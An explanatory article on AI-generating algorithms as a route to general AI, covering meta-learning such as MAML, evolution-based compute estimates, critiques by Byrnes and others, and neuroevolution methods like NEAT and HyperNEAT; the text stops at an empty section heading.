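# AI-generating algorithms as a proposed route to general intelligence

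## What an AI-generating algorithm is

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is an algorithm that automatically learns how to produce general artificial intelligence, meaning AI roughly as smart as a human or smarter. Researchers who follow this approach write a comparatively simple search process and give it a great deal of computation to find the parts of an intelligent system, the way to train them and the tasks to train them on, instead of designing and assembling the parts themselves. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, named the approach and argued for it in *AI-GAs* (2019). According to *Jeff Clune CV*, he is now a professor at the University of British Columbia and, since January 2026, a co-founder of Recursive, a company that works on automating AI research.

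### What people choose when they train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for a given input. Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. A formula called the loss, written $L(w)$, measures how wrong the network's outputs are when its weights are $w$. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the computer moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

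In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and occasionally receives a reward, but it is never given the right answers. Turing (1950) described the principle that a reward signal should make the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal should make the events that led up to it less likely to.

Training a neural network requires an architecture, a learning rule and a training environment. The architecture is the pattern of units and connections. The learning rule is the formula by which experience changes the weights, such as plain gradient descent or a refinement of it like Adam. The training environment is the data, game or set of tasks that the network learns from. In ordinary machine learning, people choose all three before training starts, and the computer learns only the weights.

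### A loop inside a loop

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses a second learning process to make some of those choices. In the inner loop, a learner learns a task. In the outer loop, another process measures how well it learned and changes the learner so that it learns better next time.

A well-known small example is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. The inner loop is one ordinary step of gradient descent on a task, with step size $a$:

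$$w' = w - a\,\nabla L(w)$$

The outer loop leaves that formula alone and changes the starting weights $w$. It does so by gradient descent too, but on a different quantity, the loss after the inner step, added up over many tasks $i$:

$$w \leftarrow w - b\,\nabla_w \sum_i L_i(w'_i)$$

Here $b$ is the outer step size, and $w'_i$ is what the starting weights turn into after one inner step on task $i$.

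Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, and the step size $a$ is 0.1. Task A has the loss $w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. Task B has the loss $4(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 3$ and rises more steeply. On task A, one inner step changes $w$ to $0.8w$ and reduces the loss to $0.64w^2$. On task B, one step moves $w$ four fifths of the way to 3 and reduces the loss to $0.16(w-3)^2$. Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the sum of the original losses and stops at $w = 2.4$, whereas MAML minimises the sum of the losses after the step and stops at $w = 0.6$.

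Before any learning, the start at 0.6 is much the worse of the two: its total loss is 23.4, against 7.2 at 2.4. After one inner step it is the better one, with 1.15 against 3.74. Gradient descent deals with task B quickly from almost anywhere, so the outer loop puts the start where task A needs it. (The outer step has to account for the way $w'$ itself depends on $w$. By the chain rule the slope of the later loss is $L'(w')\,(1 - aL''(w))$, a gradient taken through a gradient, and the second derivative in it is what makes the method expensive.)

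Finn and colleagues first tried this on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the network saw ten points and took one gradient step with $a = 0.01$. After the outer loop had run over many such waves, the network could fit a new one from as few as five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it filled in the other half correctly, so it had learned that the curves repeat. A network that simply trained on all the waves and then took gradient steps on the same points could not do this.

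On a harder test, the network was given one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and then had to sort new pictures into those categories. MAML sorted 48.7% correctly, compared with 28.9% for conventional fine-tuning and 20% for guessing. Dropping the second derivatives lowered the score only to 48.1% and made the network computation about a third faster. The method also worked in reinforcement learning, where simulated running robots adjusted to a new target speed or direction within a few gradient steps.

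MAML learns only a set of starting weights. Finn and colleagues chose the architecture, the gradient-descent rule and the family of tasks, and they tested the result on new tasks from that same family. Clune describes a second kind of meta-learning in which the outer loop produces the learning rule itself. It uses a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself. The outer loop trains the weights and then freezes them, so during a task the network learns only through changes in its activity. Since a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, the outer loop could in principle find a learning rule better than any that people have written. In 2019 the evidence came from simple tasks, on which such networks had learned to balance exploring against using what they already knew.

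### Turing's child machine and Schmidhuber's thesis

The idea of searching for a learner is as old as the field. Turing guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits to do well at the imitation game, now called the Turing test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write such a program by hand in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

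Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt, so he proposed that an experimenter teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He considered the experimenter's role in this search an advantage, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. In Clune's proposal, an algorithm does the experimenter's job.

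In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a system to treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. According to his later account, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), he applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by variation and selection, to itself. He added a level to evolve better methods of evolving, and further levels above that. He also conceded in the thesis that the computers of the day were clearly too weak for his more ambitious scheme.

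Schmidhuber defines metalearning more strictly than most. For him, true metalearning starts from a learning algorithm that is written in a universal programming language and can rewrite its own code in any computable way. He excludes transfer from one data set to another and the tuning of a few settings. MAML seems not to meet this definition, because it never changes its gradient-descent formula. Clune still counts MAML as metalearning, and cites a theoretical result that methods of this kind can represent any learning algorithm.

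### The manual path

Clune first describes the approach other researchers take, which he calls the manual path. In the first of its two phases, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. Most machine-learning papers introduce or refine a single block, such as convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image), attention (letting a network weight some parts of its input more than others), a form of memory, or a bonus for exploring. Clune lists several dozen blocks in a table he calls "very partial". Nobody knows how many more there are, or which variant of each is the right one.

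In the second phase, researchers have to combine the blocks, and Clune thinks they rarely mention how hard this would be. Choosing whether to include each of thirty blocks already gives about a billion possible combinations, before anyone picks a variant of each block. The designer also can't test each block alone and keep the good ones, because a block that helps in one combination may do harm in another. Someone would then have to debug a machine in which dozens or hundreds of the blocks are themselves trained networks that nobody fully understands. The most ambitious combinations Clune could point to in 2019 had joined about six to thirteen blocks, and the teams that built them could not work out what each block contributed, let alone try the alternatives.

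Clune also argues that scientific careers reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, while the second phase might need something like the Apollo programme. This part of the argument is weaker, since institutions can reorganise when they have reason to, as Clune acknowledges of the large AI laboratories. He allows that the manual path might need only a few blocks, but he says that outcome would vindicate AI-GAs, which makes the thesis harder to test.

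### The record of learned components

The case for AI-generating algorithms rests on a historical pattern. People first try to program a capability directly. When that proves too hard, they design some components and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and computation, the algorithm learns the whole capability, and the learned version works better and applies more widely.

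Computer vision is Clune's clearest example of learned methods replacing hand-designed ones. In the early decades, programmers wrote vision systems by hand that worked poorly. In a later hybrid period, researchers designed features such as HOG and SIFT, which summarise the edges and distinctive points in a picture, and a learning algorithm learned to classify images from those summaries. From around 2012, neural networks learned their own features directly from the pixels, and the hand-made ones fell out of use. The same shift happened in speech recognition and translation.

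Researchers had long designed network architectures by hand, but by 2019 the best published results on the image benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet came from architectures found by a search algorithm. Clune expects the same to happen to everything else that machine-learning researchers now design.

Sutton (2019) had just drawn a similar conclusion from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*, and Clune relies on it. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Sutton advised building in only the "meta-methods" that can find and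 capture the complexity of the world. Clune takes this advice literally and calls for a method that finds other methods.

### The three pillars

An AI-GA has to learn what people normally choose. Clune divides this into three pillars: learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating training environments. Work on the first two goes back decades, but the third had received very little attention by 2019, and Clune thought it the hardest. It is needed because a researcher who meta-learns a learning algorithm must still design the tasks to meta-learn on, as Finn and colleagues did with their sine waves. Clune proposes learning the tasks too, including their order and the reward that defines success in each.

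People would still supply some ingredients of an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA). Clune's examples are the kinds of artificial neuron available to the search and the rule for moving solutions from one environment to another. He hypothesizes that an AI-GA needs fewer hand-made ingredients than a hand-made intelligence does, and that these ingredients will be easier to combine. According to Clune, nobody had yet tried to combine the three pillars.

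The other argument for the proposal is that something like it has worked once. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent algorithm, started with the first replicators and eventually produced the human mind. This took an enormous amount of computation, so the open problem is how to keep what made evolution succeed while using a feasible amount of computation.

Despite that precedent, Clune insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach". The outer loop can be evolution, but it can also be gradient descent (as in MAML), reinforcement learning or, with some further invention, Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which candidate to try next. He also rejects the label for a tactical reason, which is that many machine-learning researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods and might dismiss his proposal too.

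### How firmly Clune held it

Claims for the AI-GA path vary in strength. In the abstract of *AI-GAs*, Clune calls the two paths "roughly equally promising". Later in the paper he judges, with "high uncertainty", that the AI-GA path is more likely to produce general AI first, but in the conclusion he says he is not trying to show that one path is faster. The abstract of a workshop talk from the same year, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, goes further, calling AI-GAs the fastest path to truly powerful AI and "an all-in bet on meta-learning".

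Clune argues that even someone who gives the AI-GA path only a 1% to 5% chance of producing general AI first should want a corresponding share of research money to go to it. In 2019 it was getting far less. His argument holds only if producing general AI sooner is worth the added danger, a condition he states and, on balance, accepts. He also expected hand-built systems to perform better and be more useful in the near to middle term, as the hand-designed image features HOG and SIFT were before 2012. Computation is the main factor that could change his forecast. He writes that he would be much more confident in the AI-GA path if vastly more computation were available immediately, since the manual path has the advantage of needing less.

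### How far the trend reaches

The historical record is good evidence about the cases in it, but it is less clear whether it extends to general intelligence. Each of those cases had a score, such as whether a vision system labeled a picture correctly or a chess program won. Learned features could replace SIFT because both could be run on the same test, and anybody could see which did better. General intelligence has no such test. Clune himself says that scientists and philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it.

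He argues that even a good measure would not help much, because for most of the search it would give no signal or a misleading one. He borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection cannot favor one over another. A score can also reward steps that lead to a dead end. Paying engineers to heat food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came out of radar.

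Jeff Clune proposes replacing the score with open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them with no fixed final goal, and he expects general intelligence to appear among the solutions. That may be the right response, but the past successes cited to support the proposal did not come from this kind of search. Learned vision systems won by optimising a known target, and an environment generator has no agreed target. The trend therefore supports the first two pillars, which are learning architectures and learning the learning rules, better than the third, which is generating environments. An architecture can be scored by the accuracy it reaches after training, and a learning rule can also be scored, as in MAML, where the outer loop minimises an ordinary loss.

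The blog essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* raises a different objection, to the second pillar. It argues that automated design suits algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to devise. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture the varied appearance of trucks and dogs. But one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the algorithm's principles are simple enough for people to think of. The essay adds that people had invented every learning algorithm then in use, and that meta-learning research had only adjusted settings inside human designs. That part of the argument is now out of date, because researchers have since published learning rules found by machine, including the reinforcement learning rule DiscoRL.

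The point about computing time has held up better. If testing one candidate learner takes months, the outer loop gets only a few dozen results, too little information to specify a new learning algorithm from scratch. Turing made the general point in 1950, when he noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of them. The obvious solution is to score candidates on small tasks that run quickly, as Finn and colleagues did, but its success depends largely on whether the candidates that do best on those tasks also do best on large ones.

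The past replacements may also have been incomplete. Sutton notes that modern vision networks dropped SIFT but kept convolution, which is a human idea about images. People stopped designing features but kept designing the networks that learn them. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) examines how far AI agents that design machine-learning methods still rely on human ideas, comparing their methods on six tasks with the designs people had already explored. Ten of the agent set-ups matched or beat the best human result. But 88% of the component choices in their best methods were ones that human methods already used, and all ten relied on ensembling, which combines several models' predictions. None of the 23 solutions outside the known design spaces ranked in the top quarter for its task. This evidence suggests that machines can take over combining building blocks, Clune's second phase, sooner than inventing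 them.

Doubts about the third pillar mostly concern whether its environments can be complex enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the agenda was a natural one given the growth in computing power. But most of the environments would have to be simulated, and Shah suspected that the real world's complexity had been crucial to evolution's success and would be very hard to reproduce.

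Clune has since revised the proposal. In his later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he keeps the trend and the three pillars but now says that an AI-GA can be built without a planet-sized computer by starting from human data such as internet text and video. The 2019 paper had mentioned such data as a way to speed up the third pillar. Using it should greatly reduce the computation the search needs, and it also means that the search starts from the work of minds that evolution has already produced.

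## Biological evolution as the one known success

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only process that has produced general intelligence, and it produced everything that an AI-generating algorithm would have to learn. It shaped the wiring of brains and the rules by which brains change during a lifetime. It also created many of the environments, because organisms are part of one another's surroundings. In Clune's example, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microorganisms that live inside them. Nobody designed any of this by hand, although physics, chemistry and a habitable planet were already in place. Human brains can also do things that played no part in their evolution, such as algebra and flying aircraft.

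For Clune this history is an existence proof, and he calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work". In steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection is a simple process that has no understanding of intelligence and does not aim at it.
2. Natural selection turned simple replicators into human minds, without any miracle along the way.
3. If a process has produced something, a process of that kind can produce it.
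4. Therefore a simple process without understanding can produce general intelligence.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is only that this route is possible. Natural selection had a whole planet and billions of years. Copying it might take more computation than anyone could ever buy, or evolution might almost always fail to produce general intelligence and have succeeded on Earth by luck.

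Other writers have gone from arguing that human-level AI is possible to forecasting that people will build it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence, people can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two versions of this inference. The first is that a blind process solved the problem, so it can't be extremely hard, and engineers will solve it by some method. The second is that computers will become fast enough to rerun a search as powerful as natural selection and get similar results. An AI-GA is a search, so Clune's proposal is closer to the second version, which also assumes that the computation will be affordable and that evolution's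 success was not a fluke.

### What evolution cost

The best-known estimate is that of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was trying to work out how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could multiply the growth rate of the world economy. One of her yardsticks, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans:

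$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra's calculation multiplies the roughly 600 million years since neurons appeared by a rate of computation estimated from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About $10^{21}$ nematodes are alive at once, and Cotra assumes that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second, for a total of $10^{25}$. Seven billion human brains at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each come to $7 \times 10^{24}$, which is nearly as much. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, so Cotra treats the average animal in the calculation as a nematode.

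Cotra acknowledges that her estimate is rough. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, as well as DNA, which might take more computation to simulate than the nervous systems of the simplest animals. It also covers only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a computer would have to simulate the environment too, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists the same omission among its criticisms.

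How much computation the environment adds depends on how realistic it has to be. Shulman and Bostrom concede that simulating it with complete physical accuracy would take far too much computation to be feasible. Using real robots would not help, since evolving them in real time might take millions of years. But they suggest that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

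Their own estimate of the brain computation is much wider than Cotra's. They start from insects, giving each of $10^{19}$ insects the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, and add a factor of ten for other animals, which makes $10^{25}$ neurons. Simulating one neuron can take anything from about one FLOP per second to ten billion, depending on how much biological detail matters. If a computer had to get through a billion years of this in one year, they calculate, it would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP per second. Over the year, that adds up to between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP. (The low end looks like a slip. The inputs they list give $10^{34}$ per second, or $3 \times 10^{41}$ in total, which is close to Cotra's figure.)

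### The gap to present computers

The largest training run known in September 2026 was that of Grok 4, xAI's language model. It used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra's estimate for evolution is $2 \times 10^{14}$ times larger. At her estimated rate, evolution performs as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training did.

If training runs grow by a factor $g$ each year, the time needed to close the gap is

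$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the required growth would take 20 years. Epoch AI's range is four- to sixfold, and the growth would take 24 years at the low end and 18 at the high end. Reaching the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would take another 15 years at the fivefold rate.

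Twenty years is probably too optimistic. Most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending, as Epoch AI reports, and spending can't keep multiplying for two decades. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training run grows only at that rate, the gap takes 36 years to close. If spending stops growing and hardware improves at the rate Shulman and Bostrom gave in 2012, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, closing the gap takes 96 years.

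One human lifetime takes far less computation than evolution did. On Cotra's figures, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP by the age of 32. Grok 4's training used 500 times that, so there is already enough computing power to run the inner loop. Most of evolution's computation was in the outer loop, which used as much as $10^{17}$ such lifetimes.

### How much of the cost a search could avoid

Clune does not expect anyone to use this much compute. He predicts that researchers will work out what role environments played in evolution and reproduce it in a simpler form, and that this will "shave orders of magnitude off the total amount of compute required". He doesn't say how many, but running the search on today's largest computers would require a reduction of about fourteen orders of magnitude.

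There are good reasons to expect an engineered search for intelligence to be far more efficient than natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as those involved in the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Where animals die young, selection for learning ability is weak because they have little time to benefit from it. Cotra adds that luck often decided which animals reproduced, whereas an engineer could test directly for the behaviour she wanted.

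She also notes that food and space, not computational efficiency, set the size of animal populations. This could matter more than all the rest. A search with $10^9$ worms at a time instead of $10^{21}$ would need twelve orders of magnitude less computation, which would nearly close the gap. But it would also try far fewer mutations, and nobody knows whether so small a population would have evolved brains.

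Shulman and Bostrom decline to estimate the total reduction in compute, saying it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A reduction of five orders of magnitude would leave the search out of reach for a long time. A reduction of 25 would bring Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP down to $10^{16}$, less than was used to train one 2010 language model in Epoch AI's records, and it would then be a little surprising that nobody has already found general AI this way.

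The best evidence that AI could need far less computation than evolution did is what trained networks can already do. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level with about $10^{23}$ FLOP, less computation than evolution performed in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. Partly for this reason, Cotra gave only a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation than the evolution anchor allows, given 2020 methods. If anything, her overall forecast has turned out too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up, but that her headline date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

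AlphaStar saved compute partly because people designed its network and learning algorithm, and because it began by imitating human players. It also used gradient descent, which calculates which way to change every weight, while evolution has to try mutations and see what survives. Clune can use gradient descent and human data too, so some of the saving carries over to an AI-GA. But AlphaStar is much weaker evidence that an algorithm can use little compute to replace the part of evolution that produced new environments and new kinds of learner.

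Clune's early experiments on generated training data show much smaller savings in computation. He and his colleagues trained one network to produce data for another, and the second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real examples. That speedup is less than one order of magnitude, on a simple task, and it does not count the computation used to train the first network.

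### Whether evolution was lucky

All these calculations assume that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could know that, and describe two possibilities. In the first, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the second, intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. In either case, all intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, because the planets where it failed have no intelligent observers. This is called an observation selection effect.

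The effect changes how much compute a rerun should be expected to need, because $10^{41}$ FLOP is the estimate for a run that succeeded. If evolution produces general intelligence on only one planet in a million, repeating the process until it succeeds would take, on average, a million planets' worth of compute, or $10^{47}$ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about what observers can infer from their own existence. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails). Each person has a numbered room, and one of them learns that hers is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all observers. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The same assumption makes evolution's success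 on Earth uninformative about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was.

The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Vastly more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so this rule makes that hypothesis about $10^{1000}$ times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, and no realistic evidence could reverse that. This would strongly support Clune's use of evolution as a precedent. But many people find the rule's consequences hard to accept. For example, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

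Without the self-indication assumption, the case has to rest on details of the evolutionary record that the selection effect does not guarantee. The most useful is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability. Observers are bound to find that every step needed to produce them happened once, but they need not find that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from humans. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a simple nervous system to this level therefore can't have depended on astronomical luck,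 at least if the common ancestor was not itself exceptional.

Shared ancestry weakens the evidence from convergence. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use proteins and regulatory genes that were already present in a common ancestor, so they are less independent than they look. That wormlike ancestor may similarly have had some rare feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend. Convergence also gives no evidence about earlier steps such as the neuron itself, which evolved only once. This gap may not matter much for an AI-GA, since its designers supply the artificial neurons, unless real neurons do something important that artificial ones lack.

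Convergent evolution does not show how hard it was to get from the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees to that of humans. Only humans have taken this last step, so Shulman, in slides on the same question, leaves open the possibility that it was hard. However, the absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach that level tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals to extinction.

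The timing of evolution gives some help here. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period for which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $t$ grows as $t^n$. Among planets that succeed before their time $T$ runs out, the fraction that have succeeded by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Intelligence appeared on Earth with roughly 1.1 billion of about 5.5 billion habitable years left, so $t/T$ is 0.8. If it required seven hard steps, 21% of the planets where intelligence evolves would produce it at least this early. With a hundred steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Each of those few steps could still have been very unlikely,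 and each could multiply the computation needed to rerun evolution.

### Byrnes's objection

Even if the savings are large and evolution was not lucky, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would still expect people to build general AI in another way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues against a specific scenario in which people write an outer search that does the real design work and finds an inner algorithm that is generally intelligent by itself and that nobody understands. He does not object to searches that tune a few settings in a human-made design.

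Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write, learning during a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers do the job that natural selection did. He expects them to write a learning algorithm that shares some principles with the one in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and to add their own reward function.

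He uses flight as his precedent, as Moravec did. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds and built an aeroplane by ordinary engineering, without breeding generations of flying machines. The example supports the general hope that engineers can solve problems nature has solved, but it counts against the idea that they will do so by repeating nature's search.

Critics of the essay replied that machine learning is unlike aircraft design because it already runs on automated search. Engineers write a short training program, and gradient descent finds billions of weights that nobody could have written. They also noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody programmed that ability, so a search had arguably already found a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in some sense, but doubts that this kind of learning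 is enough, because people keep changing what they know as they think about a problem, while GPT-3's weights stay fixed. The critics answered that an outer loop could produce a learner that changes its own weights. Clune had described small networks of this sort in 2019.

Byrnes also predicts that an algorithm found by blind search would run many orders of magnitude more slowly than one that people understand, because its workings would be too opaque for programmers or their software tools to speed it up. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers can choose a network that suits their hardware and search within it, as they do now.

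Byrnes's doubts about how much an outer loop can design are harder to answer. Critics cited a 2021 evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately made their search space broad enough to include known methods. Running the result would also take thousands of lines of human-written code, and the search had contributed only one formula. By his calculation, that formula contained at most 104 bits. The human genome, which evolved without any human-written code, holds about six billion.

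## Neuroevolution and compact genomes for large networks

The human genome's six billion bits are far too few to list the connections in a human brain. Neuroevolution, the improvement of neural networks by variation and selection, has a related problem. If the genome stores every weight separately, each new connection adds another number to the search. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to make the genome much smaller than the network. The other, more recent, is to use enough computation to search over all the weights.

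### From NEAT to HyperNEAT

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. NEAT starts with very simple networks and mutates them by changing a weight or adding a unit or connection. A new unit often needs time before it helps, so NEAT makes similar networks share their fitness, which protects networks with new structure from older ones that evolution has already tuned. Each gene also carries a record of its history, so NEAT can line up matching genes when it crosses two networks with different wiring. On a difficult reinforcement learning benchmark, NEAT beat the best method that kept the wiring fixed.

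NEAT uses a direct encoding, with a gene for every connection. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) describes HyperNEAT, which uses an indirect encoding. In an indirect encoding, the genome is a compact description from which a computer generates a much larger network. The experimenter gives every neuron in the large network a position on a grid. The genome is a second, small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. To build the large network, the computer gives the small one the coordinates of every pair of neurons. NEAT evolves only the small network. The small network's units compute functions such as a Gaussian (a bell curve), which produces symmetry, or a sine wave, which produces repetition.

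Suppose there are three input neurons at positions $a = -1, 0, 1$ and three output neurons at positions $b = -1, 0, 1$, and the genome computes

$$w(a,b) = 2e^{-(a-b)^2} - 1$$

The nine weights are then:

| | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at −1 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.96 |
| Input at 0 | −0.26 | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| Input at 1 | −0.96 | −0.26 | 1.00 |

Each input excites the output directly opposite and inhibits the others, more strongly the further away they are. The pattern is left-right symmetric, and the genome needs only four numbers to produce it: the weights 1 and −1 on the two coordinates, the 2 in front of the bell curve and the constant −1. If a mutation flips the sign of $b$, the formula contains $(a+b)^2$ instead, and each input excites the output at its mirror-image position. In a direct encoding, four weights would have to change together to get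 the same result.

The same four numbers would specify the million weights between two layers of a thousand neurons. Stanley and colleagues point out that a genome of this kind can produce the same pattern at any resolution, so a network can take on more inputs and outputs without evolving further. Their networks for a visual discrimination task had more than eight million connections. But people still chose the number and positions of the neurons, so HyperNEAT evolved less of the large network's architecture than NEAT did. It could remove a connection only by setting its weight to zero.

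### Regular and irregular problems

HyperNEAT should do best on problems whose solutions contain repeated patterns. In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) tested this by making three problems gradually less regular. They compared HyperNEAT with NEAT and with a version of NEAT that had fixed wiring.

In the simplest problem, evolution had to match a target set of 81 weights. When all the targets had the same value, HyperNEAT was ahead of fixed-wiring NEAT after 1,000 generations. When 90% of the targets shared a value, the two methods tied, and at 80% or below HyperNEAT did worse. It found the common value quickly, but hundreds of generations later it still had not learned the targets that differed.

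The most realistic problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot run, using a network with 800 connections. Clune and colleagues made the problem less regular by adding a small fixed error, of up to 2.5 degrees, to the commands that some of the robot's 12 joints received. HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings when at most one joint was faulty. Fixed-wiring NEAT beat HyperNEAT when eight joints were faulty, and both direct encodings did when all 12 were. The remaining problem involved copying each input to a particular output. HyperNEAT did best on every version of it on a large grid, but its lead disappeared on smaller grids, where the wiring pattern had to repeat fewer times.

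The robots also showed the benefits of regularity. HyperNEAT's best robots bounded or galloped with coordinated legs, while most of the direct encodings' robots flailed and tripped. During evolution, the researchers scored each robot over six seconds. When they removed the time limit, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going for more than six seconds on average. Each run evolved a controller for one body and one task, using 150 robots per generation for 1,000 generations, or at most about ten days of simulated time.

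According to *Data from: Improving HybrID* (2018), most real problems are mostly regular with some exceptions, and indirect encodings struggle with the exceptions. Clune and colleagues had already proposed a remedy called HybrID, in which an indirect encoding sets a pattern of weights and a direct encoding then adjusts individual weights. It matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity. They suggest that in animals, learning during a lifetime may make these adjustments. That would suit an AI-generating algorithm, because the outer loop could search over short genomes and leave the details to the inner loop.

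### The genomic bottleneck

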